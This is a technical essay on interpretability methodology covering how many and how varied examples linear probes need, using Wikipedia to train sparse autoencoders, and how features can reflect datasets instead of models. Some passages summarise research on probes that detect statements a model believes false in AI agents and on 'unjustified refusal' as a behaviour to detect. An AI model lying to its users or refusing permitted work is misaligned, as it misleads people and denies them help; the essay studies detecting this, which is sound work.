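A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level at which the curve flattens, k is the curve's steepness and m is the half-gain size. When n = m, the denominator is 2, so the AUROC is halfway between L and U. For example, if a probe's AUROC starts at 0.5, levels off at 0.9 and reaches 0.7 with 20 examples, its half-gain size is 20.

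The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction. Probes trained on conversations from the test sources reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts, so the difference isn't simply because instruction is harder to read from the activations. The concept and test set explained 42 to 45% of the variation in log half-gain size, while the writing model, probed model and prompt together explained less than 10%. Random variation and interactions accounted for most of the rest.

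### How far one kind can replace another

Instruction has six kinds, so a mixed dataset of a given size contains fewer examples of each. To find out whether this explains the larger need, Checkervarty trained three sets of probes for each test set: one on its own kind, one on the whole mixture, and one on the mixture without that kind. Comparing them gives two statistics:

R = half-gain size of the mixture / half-gain size of the test set's own kind

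G = gain from the mixture without that kind / gain from the whole mixture

R is 1 if any kind of text can replace any other. If the other kinds are useless, R should equal K, the number of kinds, because only one example in K helps. G is the share of the improvement that remains without any examples of the kind being tested.

The third statistic, T, is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of text and tested on the other kinds in the same dataset, so it can be computed without a learning curve. A T of 1 means perfect transfer, and 0.5 means none.

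Checkervarty computed all three for generated conversations and again for real ones. The medians are:

| Concept | Data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
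| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

R is the median of many separate ratios, so it does not equal the ratio of the two medians beside it.

A probe needs only about 7 to 11 generated conversations of its own kind to make half its gain, whatever the concept. An instruction probe needs about ten times as many mixed examples as the other two probes, but only 1.6 times as many examples of its own kind. On a log scale, poor transfer between kinds accounts for 79% of the gap in mixed examples needed for generated data and 66% for real data.

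Examples of one high-stakes kind of text can almost fully replace examples of another, even though a clinical document looks nothing like a record of an agent calling tools. The probe directions for these kinds are also about as far from parallel as those for the instruction kinds. Probes with nearly perpendicular directions can still classify each other's examples well, which weakens the argument from geometry that Azizian and colleagues make. They found that probes with more similar directions transferred better, but similarity explained only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

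Transfer can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusal scored close to chance on every other kind of instruction, but a probe trained on those other kinds achieved 85% of the usual gain on refusals.

The exact values are uncertain. For a third of the learning curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten, and R for a single test set and writing model can be just as imprecise. The differences between concepts are more reliable, because they appear in both generated and real data. But three concepts are too few to show how common each pattern is.

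### Splitting a fixed budget

A simplified calculation shows what these patterns mean for a researcher with a fixed number of examples. Suppose there are six equally important kinds, each with a half-gain size of 10, and let k = 1. With x useful examples, a probe then makes

x / (x + 10)

of its possible gain. An example of the kind under test counts as 1, and an example of any other kind counts as s, where s is 1 for full substitution and 0 for none. If the researcher can afford 120 examples, the average share of the possible gain across all six kinds is:

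| How the 120 examples are split | s = 1 | s = 0.3 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of one kind | 92% | 81% | 15% |
| 40 of each of three kinds | 92% | 82% | 40% |
| 20 of each of six kinds | 92% | 83% | 67% |

The split makes no difference with full substitution, but without any substitution, covering all six kinds gives more than four times the gain of concentrating on one. The middle column is close to the result for full substitution because even a modest rate of substitution adds up over 120 examples.

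In an equal mixture of K kinds, this model implies

R = K / (1 + s(K − 1))

Solving for s with Checkervarty's values for generated data gives about 0.78 for high-stakes, 0.30 for harmful and 0.03 for instruction. At the last value, an example of another kind counts as about a fortieth of an example of the right kind, so 500 of them count as about 13. That is more than the half-gain size of 11, which is why an instruction probe can have an R near 6 and still make two thirds of its gain without examples of its own kind.

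The calculation also shows that an experiment is easy to misread if it adds kinds and examples together. Suppose the researcher starts with 120 examples of one kind and adds 120 of another. With full substitution, the average gain rises from 92% to 96%, but 120 more examples of the first kind would have raised it just as much. With no substitution, the new kind raises the average gain from 15% to 31%, while 120 more of the first kind would raise it only to 16%.

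Concentrating the budget on fewer kinds of text is sometimes better than spreading it, because some learning curves start slowly and a few examples of a kind achieve very little. With k = 2, no substitution and 30 examples, five examples of each of the six kinds give an average of 20% of the gain, while ten of each of three kinds give 25%. This matches the earlier argument that coverage requires enough examples of each concept, not just one.

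For real planning, Checkervarty suggests estimating R from transfer alone:

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

This formula is a straight line from R = 1 at perfect transfer to R = K at chance. Multiplying R by the half-gain size of a single kind gives a rough half-gain size for the mixture. The estimated R was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 real test sets and 8 of 13 generated ones. The formula can badly underestimate how many examples are needed. For one instruction kind in the generated data, it gave an R of 3.1, but the measured value was 32, well above the supposed maximum of 6.

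### Experiments with a fixed total

Checkervarty's data also allows a direct comparison at equal size. A "general" prompt gave the writing model only a definition of the concept and an example, while a "detailed" prompt also described the kinds in the test. Averaging the reported AUROCs over the four writing models gives:

| Concept | General, 80 examples | General, 590 | Detailed, 80 | Detailed, 590 |
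|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the "instruction" probe, 80 examples of the right kinds of text worked as well as 590 general ones. For the "high-stakes" probe, the 80 worked better, and for the "harmful" probe, the detailed prompt made little difference. Because that prompt described the test sets, the comparison is as much evidence for matching the data to the intended use as for variety.

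In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) also held the total number of examples fixed, but they trained a more complex tool than a probe. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers compared training on 400,000 examples of two kinds of task with training on 400,000 examples that included a third kind, predicting the text around an activation. Adding the third kind improved most scores, even though it took up 60% of the examples, leaving fewer of the first two kinds. Increasing the three-kind mixture to a million examples improved the oracle further, so both variety and size helped.

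The strongest evidence on the other side is an experiment in *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, using 28 families of conversations. For each total number of examples, they varied how many families the examples came from, with an equal share from each, and repeated this for 10 random orderings of the families. They tested four probe designs on 14 scenarios from a separate benchmark of AI agents at work.

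Varying the number of families changed average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 examples in total, and by at most 0.005 with 39,000. By contrast, increasing the total from 39,000 to about 153,000 while keeping all 28 families raised average AUROC for all four probe designs on each of three models, although some of the gains were tiny.

Variety did help at the smaller total of 6,000 examples. Of 108 comparisons between numbers of families, 16 showed a clear gain from having more families, and 15 of those were at 6,000 examples. Chance alone would produce about three. Most of the gains at 6,000 were over using a single family, and for three of the four designs these ranged from 0.016 to 0.049. At 3,000 examples, results varied too much between orderings to tell whether variety helped.

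No family has more than 7,522 usable examples, so the experiment could not test very few families at the larger totals. At 39,000 examples, it compared only 14 families with 28. This comparison shows that adding more families when there are already many helps little, but it doesn't show that a single family would be enough.

### Can transfer explain the disagreement?

Differences in how well probes transfer could reconcile most of these results. This is an inference, because Hollinsworth and colleagues did not report how well a probe trained on one family works on another, and Liu and colleagues did not report this for most of their datasets.

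Hollinsworth and colleagues built their families in a way that suggests high transfer between them. For 19 of the 28, they took an existing dataset and added a yes-or-no follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" They asked the agents in the test the same sort of question. A new family therefore often changes the subject while the probe's task stays much the same, which resembles the high-stakes pattern. The small penalty for using one family at 6,000 examples also suggests high transfer.

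Liu and colleagues' tasks differ more in form, from answering short questions to writing summaries. Their TruthfulQA probe was close to chance on other datasets, so adding other kinds of text could improve it a lot. Ten examples per dataset is also close to the number that gave Checkervarty half the gain for a single kind of text, and examples from each of the 41 datasets can slightly improve results on the others. In Azizian and colleagues' experiment, transfer was so low that only examples of the target task closed the gap.

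A rival explanation is that variety matters only when data is scarce, since Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more examples than Checkervarty. The benefit of variety did fade as the total grew, which fits the s = 0.3 column, where enough examples of other kinds eventually make up for missing ones, better than the s = 0 column. If their families could not replace one another, the benefit should have remained, because extra examples of families the probe had already learned would not make up for the missing ones.

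The number of kinds also depends partly on how researchers label the data. Splitting one family of questions into history and geography doubles K without changing the data. Variety will therefore seem to add less in a study of many similar families than in a study of a few very different tasks. Measuring T between the groups would make such studies easier to compare.

However, transfer doesn't explain everything. With 39,000 examples, Hollinsworth and colleagues already had about 1,400 in each of their 28 families, more than a hundred times the half-gain size that Checkervarty measured for one kind of text. Increasing the dataset to 153,000 examples still raised the AUROC of one nonlinear probe design by 0.175 on Kimi K3, while the linear design gained only 0.007. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the probe as well as the text, and Checkervarty's half-gain sizes of 7 to 11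 examples may hold only for simple linear probes.

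## What an encyclopedia can and cannot reveal

A researcher who wants to cover many concepts needs text organised by subject, and an encyclopedia is the obvious source. Each article stays on one subject for hundreds of words, so the concept appears in several sentences of even a short extract. Rare subjects also have their own articles. The web has far more text about film stars than about species of moss, but taking the same number of tokens from every encyclopedia article gives a moss species as much weight as a film star.

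Wikipedia is the usual choice because of its size. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that the English edition had about 7 million articles and over 5 billion words in December 2025, or roughly 700 words per article. By November 2026, the edition had passed 7.2 million articles.

Wikipedia also comes with labels that would take years to produce by hand. Links show what an ambiguous word refers to, so "Mercury" may link to the planet in one article and to the metal in another. Categories group articles on similar subjects. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, lists facts about each subject, such as what kind of thing it is and which country it is in.

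An SAE may not find a concept for each of the seven million subjects, however. With equal tokens from every article, each subject makes up one seven-millionth of the text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, an SAE would need about 7 million alive latents to have one for a typical single subject. Groups of subjects are much easier to find. If a researcher takes equal numbers of articles from 2,000 categories, each category makes up 1/2,000 of the text. A dictionary with 16,000 alive latents should then have one for a category's main concept, as long as the concept is present on at least one in eight of that category's tokens.

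### Word senses in Wikipedia

Researchers extracted features from Wikipedia in bulk before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) trained word vectors on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. A word vector is a list of numbers (300 here) that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with. Unlike an activation, it doesn't change with context, so all the senses of a word share one vector.

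Under a simplified model of how text is generated, they proved that the shared vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors that the senses would have had separately. For two senses of "tie", this gives

v(tie) ≈ [f₁ / (f₁ + f₂)] v(clothing) + [f₂ / (f₁ + f₂)] v(drawn match)

where f₁ and f₂ count how often the corpus uses each sense. If the corpus mentions drawn matches four times as often as neckties, the drawn match has 80% of the weight. A collection of fashion magazines would give a very different vector for the same word.

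Arora and colleagues tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into invented words with two known "senses", then training vectors for the invented words. The vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted averages when there were ten pairs. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still above 0.7.

They then looked for a dictionary of directions, which they named "atoms of discourse", that could rebuild every word vector from a few entries:

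v(w) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ Aⱼ, with at most five of the weights αⱼ different from zero

They settled on about 2,000 atoms. At that size, runs from different random starting points produced largely the same atoms, and merging two runs and removing duplicates hardly enlarged the set. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

The words closest to each atom show its subject. One atom is about orchestras, another about cell membranes and another about thoroughbred racing. The five atoms for "tie" cover clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last one, opera singers, is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say mistakes are common in the final atom or two.

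One of the atoms for "spring" clearly reflects the corpus it came from. Its closest words are "humid", "winters", "summers", "ppen", "warm" and "temperatures". "ppen" is almost certainly a fragment of "Köppen", the name of a climate classification that appears in a stock sentence in many Wikipedia articles about towns. Another corpus would probably produce a weather atom without "ppen".

This method also gave rare words more influence than an SAE would. Common words dominate an SAE's loss, but Arora and colleagues minimised the error summed over the vocabulary, so each word counted once. This has much the same effect as flattening the word frequencies, and may be one reason so few atoms could cover such specialised subjects.

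In the final test, the algorithm was given a word and 20 candidate senses, of which 3.5 were correct on average. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the correct senses. Random choices would have been right about 18% of the time. The algorithm did about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. But it needed the word vectors as well as the atoms, because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary.

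### Wikidata labels with other text

Wikidata's labels are useful even when the text comes from elsewhere. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed seven Pythia models for more than 100 features in ten categories. Each probe could use at most k neurons, the individual units in the model's feed-forward layers. With k = 1, the probe identifies the neuron that best predicts a feature.

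Seventeen of the features came from Wikidata and covered people's sex or gender, whether they were alive, six occupations, five kinds of athlete and two political parties. Gurnee and colleagues looked up people's names in Wikidata, then searched for them in the test portion of the Pile. They cut each passage to 128 tokens ending with the name, which gave 3,000 to 6,000 passages for each group of features.

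Two precautions kept the probes from relying on particular names. No name appeared more than three times in a dataset, so a few famous people could not dominate it. The probes also used only the activations on the surname, because a first name often indicates a person's gender.

Some of the neurons still did not match their labels. The neurons that best identified particular kinds of athlete also fired on many other words about the same sport. The neuron for ice hockey players seemed to be about Canada instead. This can happen even when all the labels are accurate, because a probe for hockey players can succeed by detecting anything that hockey players tend to share.

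Gurnee and colleagues use politicians to explain why the negative examples matter. If a dataset contains only the names of politicians and of other people, a probe can succeed by detecting political content of any kind, such as the name of a party. If the negatives are random words, very few refer to people, so the probe can succeed by detecting people. A good dataset needs both people who aren't politicians and political text that isn't about a politician.

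### Known and unknown entities

A third way to use an encyclopedia is to write new sentences from its facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and wrote prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model completed at least two facts about it correctly and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. Lucky guesses could put some entities in the wrong group.

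They ran the prompts through Gemma 2 models and applied public SAEs to the activation on the last token of each name. For each latent, they computed a separation score:

s = (share of known entities on which it fires) − (share of unknown entities on which it fires)

To find latents for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They scored each latent separately on the four types of entity and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. This favored a latent that worked reasonably well for all four types over one that worked only for films. They also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile.

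The best latents for known entities fired on names like "12 Angry Men", and the best latents for unknown entities fired on invented names like "20 Angry Men". The scores were highest from about layer 9 of the smaller model, which has 26 layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the latents for unknown entities fired more often on these.

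When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unknown-entity latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all of their questions, saying that it lacked the information. The effect was weaker in the 9B model. The SAEs had been fitted to the base models, so a feature found with encyclopedia facts and a general SAE can affect a chat model's behaviour too.

In another experiment, researchers compared a chat model's activations before right and wrong answers about films, cities and songs. One latent distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73. Based on those prompts, a researcher might name it "the model is about to make a mistake". But on web text, it fired on reports that the cause of a fire was still under investigation and that a patient's condition was undisclosed. A better name would be "something is unknown", which the encyclopedia prompts alone would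 not have suggested.

### A worked example: volcanoes

A researcher looking for a model's features for volcanoes and many other subjects should first sample articles evenly across subjects. Wikipedia's categories overlap, so it is easier to group articles by the type Wikidata lists for each subject. Taking 500 from each of 2,000 groups gives a million articles. The researcher should also record each group's original share of Wikipedia.

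The next step is to cap the tokens from each article, for example at 256. Without a cap, one article of 20,000 tokens would count as much as 78 articles of 256 tokens. The capped sample has 256 million activations. Koriagin and colleagues' results on web text levelled off in this range for a dictionary of 128,000 latents.

Wikipedia articles tend to open in the same way, so their first 256 tokens are not the best sample. The researcher can instead run the whole article up to the end of a random stretch, so that the model has the context, and keep only the activations from that stretch. Gurnee and colleagues similarly took random stretches of parliamentary speeches, because the openings could reveal which country a speaker came from. Discarding the first token also helps, because its activation is abnormally large in many models.

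The researcher then averages the activations within each article, so that every article counts equally, and computes the background mean m over all the articles. Subtracting m from the average for volcano articles gives a first direction for volcanoes. But this direction also includes everything else that sets those articles apart from the rest of Wikipedia, such as being about geography.

A better contrast uses articles about other landforms, such as canyons, lakes and ordinary mountains:

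θ = μ(volcanoes) − μ(other landforms)

The background mean cancels here, but it is still useful for setting the zero point of the scores. To see what the contrast achieves, let v be the model's direction for volcanoes, g its direction for landforms in general and p its direction for countries around the Pacific, where many volcanoes are. Suppose that all three have length 1 and are at right angles, and that p is present in half of the volcano articles, a tenth of the other landform articles and almost none of the rest of Wikipedia. The results are then:

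| Volcano articles compared with | Direction found | Cosine similarity to v |
|---|---|---|
| All articles | v + g + 0.5p | 0.67 |
| Other landforms | v + 0.4p | 0.93 |
| Other landforms in the same countries | v | 1.00 |

As with the truth probes, more examples of the same kind would not improve the first two results. Real articles differ in many more ways than this, so even the last comparison would not be perfect.

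A researcher who doesn't want to choose every contrast in advance can instead train an SAE on the whole sample. They can then compute Ferrando and colleagues' separation score for each latent, with volcano articles in place of known entities and articles on other landforms in place of unknown ones. Taking the lowest score across countries also helps here. Suppose one latent scores 0.95 in Indonesia, 0.93 in Italy, 0.94 in the United States and 0.10 in Iceland, while another scores about 0.70 in all four. The first has the higher average, but it may be a latent for cone-shaped mountains, since many Icelandic volcanoes erupt from long cracks in the ground.

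With either method, the researcher next ranks held-out articles from all 2,000 groups. For the contrast direction, an article with average activation h scores θ · (h − m). The researcher should read articles from the whole range of scores, because a name based only on the highest-scoring ones can be wrong, as researchers found with the older language model BERT. If the articles on Pompeii, obsidian and geysers score as high as the one on Mount Etna, "volcanic activity" is a better name than "volcano". If the researcher needs a direction for volcanoes only, the first three articles belong among the negative examples.

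### Testing the direction

A balanced test makes a direction look more specific than it is. Suppose a cutoff on the score accepts 90% of volcano articles and 1% of other articles. If half of the test articles are about volcanoes, 99% of the accepted ones will be too. In the evenly sampled set, where only one article in 2,000 is about a volcano, 4% of the accepted articles will be about volcanoes.

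Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95 on their test, but less than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score.

The held-out articles should include some about volcanoes in countries that the researcher left out of the fitting data. The researcher then needs to test the direction on text from outside encyclopedias, such as news reports of eruptions, travellers' questions on a forum and scenes from novels. Some passages should describe an eruption without the word "volcano", and others should use the word figuratively, as in "sitting on a volcano". Finally, the researcher should check that adding the direction to the model's activations on neutral text makes words about eruptions more likely.

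### SAEs trained on Wikipedia

Several recent papers have trained SAEs on Wikipedia, but this is not the norm. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the Pile as the standard training set, and Wikipedia is only one part of the Pile.

The largest example is *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), which used about 500 million English tokens to study Gemma 2-2B. It chose articles at random from the 2 million longest, to avoid low-quality stubs, and took the first 256 tokens of each. Reaching 500 million tokens this way requires 1.95 million articles, so the sample included nearly all of the 2 million. But the length filter excluded roughly 70% of English Wikipedia. Articles on rare subjects are often short, so the filter may have removed some of the concepts that make an encyclopedia attractive.

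It also joined the extracts to fill the model's context window, which puts about 32 article openings in each block of 8,192 tokens. *Breaking the Block* found that joining unrelated conversations made latents harder to interpret. Joining unrelated articles could have the same effect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used far less text and kept the entries separate. It took 5 million activations from WikiText-103, a collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles, cut each entry at 128 tokens, and subtracted the mean activation before training. It used this one source to study eight models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 32,768 latents. Five million activations are enough to study how SAEs behave, but Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that few of the latents would match those from a much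 larger sample.

A search turned up no study that compares SAEs trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia and web text. The case for encyclopedic text therefore rests on the arguments about concept frequency and on indirect evidence like Arora and colleagues' atoms. A direct test would train SAEs of the same width on, say, 500 million tokens from each source, with the same model and several random seeds. It would count how many concepts on a fixed list have a latent, using example sentences from other sources. A third set of SAEs, trained on Wikipedia text that was not evenly sampled, would show whether any advantage came from the text or from the sampling.

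### Subjects that Wikipedia neglects

Sampling topics evenly can't make up for articles that nobody has written. *Life Histories of Taboo Knowledge Artifacts* (2024) lists topics where earlier research found gaps in Wikipedia's coverage, including women, mental health, LGBTQ subjects, and hip hop and Latin music performers. In mid-2024, about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies were of women.

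Coverage is just as uneven by region. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) counted 237,000 biographies, each available in at least two languages, of people born between 1100 and 1900. Of these people, 77.9% had lived in Europe or North America. Taking equal numbers of painters, scientists and generals would leave this imbalance within each group, so the researcher also has to balance each group by region and gender.

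Wikidata has similar gaps, which limit how well it can help with the balancing. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on the subject, reports that Wikidata tends to have more and better content about Western cultures, and that 11 languages account for half of its content. An entry may lack a person's occupation only because no volunteer has added it. Treating missing facts as negative examples would therefore mislabel many people from poorly covered countries.

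Adding other languages helps only if people wrote the articles. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more articles than any edition except English, but Seets and colleagues note that an automated program creates articles in it. Thousands of articles from one template add very few new kinds of sentence. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* limited this problem by choosing its non-English text in proportion to each edition's number of active users, which is low for Cebuano.

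### Kinds of text that Wikipedia lacks

Wikipedia's gaps in style are larger than its gaps in subject. It has some text that resembles the scientific papers in the Pile, but little that resembles the Pile's computer code, books, film subtitles or questions from online forums. It also has few instructions to a reader, few conversations and hardly any first-person speech outside quotations.

For some features, articles about a behavior can't replace examples of it. Wikipedia has long articles on fraud, propaganda and lying, so an SAE could learn a latent for deception as a topic. But the writers of those articles are not trying to deceive anyone. However many of them the researcher adds, the SAE might never learn a feature that is active when a model writes something it represents as false. The Pile SAE had the same problem with refusal.

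Wikipedia's neutral style makes some features hard to find, because a feature has to vary within a dataset to be found there. Formality, politeness and anger vary much less in Wikipedia than in most collections of text. A model may well have a feature for encyclopedic writing too, since Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for some sources of text, including one that fired on US patent documents. If every text in the sample is from Wikipedia, that feature is always active. Subtracting the background mean then removes most of it, and an SAE can absorb it into its offset without using a latent.

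### Templates and names

Where the style does vary, it often varies with the label. Wikipedia biographies usually open with "was" if the person is dead and "is" if the person is alive, so a probe trained to identify living people could be very accurate just by detecting the verb. The dates in brackets after the name also show whether the person is alive. Gurnee and colleagues avoided both clues by taking their passages from the Pile and using only the activations on the surname, before any verb that followed it.

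Many volcano articles open by naming the type of volcano and the country, and their titles often begin with "Mount". A probe that has learned these clues would do well on held-out Wikipedia articles, which share them, but it might do badly on a letter from somebody who watched an eruption. Masking the title and first sentence, or rewriting some articles as dialogue or news, would show how much the probe depends on these clues.

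Capping each name at a few appearances reduces the probe's reliance on specific names, which are another shortcut. If a tenth of the articles about volcanoes mention Krakatoa, part of the volcano direction will represent Krakatoa. The researcher should also keep all articles that discuss the same volcano on one side of the split between fitting and testing. Otherwise the probe can rely on a name that appeared in the fitting data.

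### Text the model has already read

Most language models have trained on Wikipedia, so they may recognise an article from its first few words. A model may represent Italy, eruptions and Pompeii as soon as it processes the name "Vesuvius", even if none of them has appeared in the text. This makes an encyclopedia good for finding features, because the concept is active early and often. It also makes it harder to show that a direction tracks the content of the text, since the same activation could come from what the model learned in training.

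Fame can also distort a contrast. Ferrando and colleagues showed that models represent whether they recognise an entity. If the volcanoes in a sample are better known than the canyons and lakes, the difference between the two averages will partly reflect recognition. The researcher can reduce this problem by using Wikipedia's published view counts to match volcanoes with landforms whose articles are viewed about as often.

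Two kinds of text help to separate what the model remembers about a subject from what it reads in the article. The first is articles about subjects that became known only after the model's training data ended, such as Ferrando and colleagues' 283 songs. The second is more practical here because new volcanoes are rare. It consists of existing articles in which the researcher replaces the names with invented ones and changes the details that would identify the place. If the score for an article on Etna stays high after these changes, the description of the eruptions is enough to activate the direction. If it drops sharply, much of the original score came from what the model knew about Etna.

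## Does a feature belong to the model or to the dataset?

A broader corpus may give a researcher more latents that are easy to name without revealing more about the model. Some of the extra latents may be features that the narrower corpus never activated. Others may only describe patterns in the text, which would show up in the activations of almost any network that processed it.

A researcher may report a feature because a concept is common in the text, even though the model doesn't use that concept. The opposite error, missing a concept because the text lacks it, is a separate problem that adding text can fix.

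### One neuron, three readings

The classic example comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT processes a whole sentence at once, not from left to right, and puts a special token before it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this token's final activation, a vector of 768 numbers, as a summary of the sentence. They computed it for 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. They call each of the 768 numbers a neuron, and they looked for the sentences that gave a single neuron its highest values.

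For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about what various songs mean. The top sentences in the question-answering passages began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would probably have called neuron 221 a neuron for song titles.

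Other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

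### How geometry produces the illusion

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's activations. Sentences from different sources lie in different regions, so a linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's source. Within each region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The top sentences for a direction often come from one small neighbourhood, so they share a subject regardless of what the direction represents.

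As a two-dimensional example, suppose the Quora questions form a disc of radius 3 around the point (0, 5), and the sentences from novels form a disc of the same size around (0, −5). A "neuron" that outputs the first coordinate scores highest on the Quora question at (3, 5) and the novel sentence at (3, −5). Both score 3, but they are 10 apart and have entirely different neighbours. The questions near the first might all be about songs, and the sentences near the second about people emptying their pockets.

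A direction can still represent something real. The researchers call a concept "global" if moving along a direction makes it more common from any starting point, and "dataset-level" if this happens only in the region one dataset occupies. To look for both, they took 915 tokens that were common in all four sources. For each neuron, they split each source's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group.

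Within a single source, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9%, so most of the trends were specific to some of the datasets. But if the sources had been independent, multiplying their rates would give only about 0.5%, so some directions seem to be global. The tokens involved were mostly quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is".

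The study covers one model and mainly its last layer. SAE latents may be less prone to this problem, because training pushes each of them to fire rarely. But researchers still name latents from their top-activating examples, so they could make the same mistake.

### Two sets of photographs, two explanations

Image models have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network twice with the same methods, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal, which are both collections of photographs with labelled objects.

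One method names each neuron after the object that activates it most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names on two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool table detector on ADE20k and a horse detector on Pascal.

Another method fits a direction for each concept, much as a linear probe does. The researchers chose 32 concepts that occurred reasonably often. The directions classified photographs well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

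The directions probably differ because the two datasets' photographs contain different mixes of other objects. Dogs, for example, are in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, so a direction fitted to Pascal may partly reflect dogs. Despite their low similarity, the directions might still work on each other's datasets, since Checkervarty found that nearly perpendicular probes could transfer well.

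Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a model with data similar to its training data. For a language model, this would favour a broad mixture of text over an encyclopedia alone.

### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any "features" in it must come from the text or from the network's design. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. In one version, they redrew every weight at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights. In another, they did the same to every weight except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. They also used the models from before their first training step.

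To score a latent's description, they showed a language model passages with some tokens marked and asked whether the latent fired on those tokens. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping AUROC scores. Explained variance was also often similar. In the smallest model, the trained version scored more clearly above the random ones, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

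The researchers also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different vector every time. Description scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random models did so well because each word always entered the network as the same vector. Even random layers turn a fixed vector for "river" into fairly consistent activations. An SAE can learn a latent for those activations, and the description "the word river" will predict when it fires.

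More complex patterns in the text can survive too. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few features, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. After multiplication by a random matrix W, it becomes

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They don't know which effect matters more in Pythia.

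A different measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, the researchers took the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t in its top examples, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires on only one word has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where latents depended less on particular words, but stayed lower in the random models.

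This matters for an encyclopedic corpus because it is full of rare names. An SAE trained on a random network's activations on Wikipedia would probably also have latents for "Krakatoa" and "Köppen". Those latents could still be real features in a trained model, since it has to represent individual words too. But counting well-described latents doesn't show that the model learned anything about volcanoes or climates.

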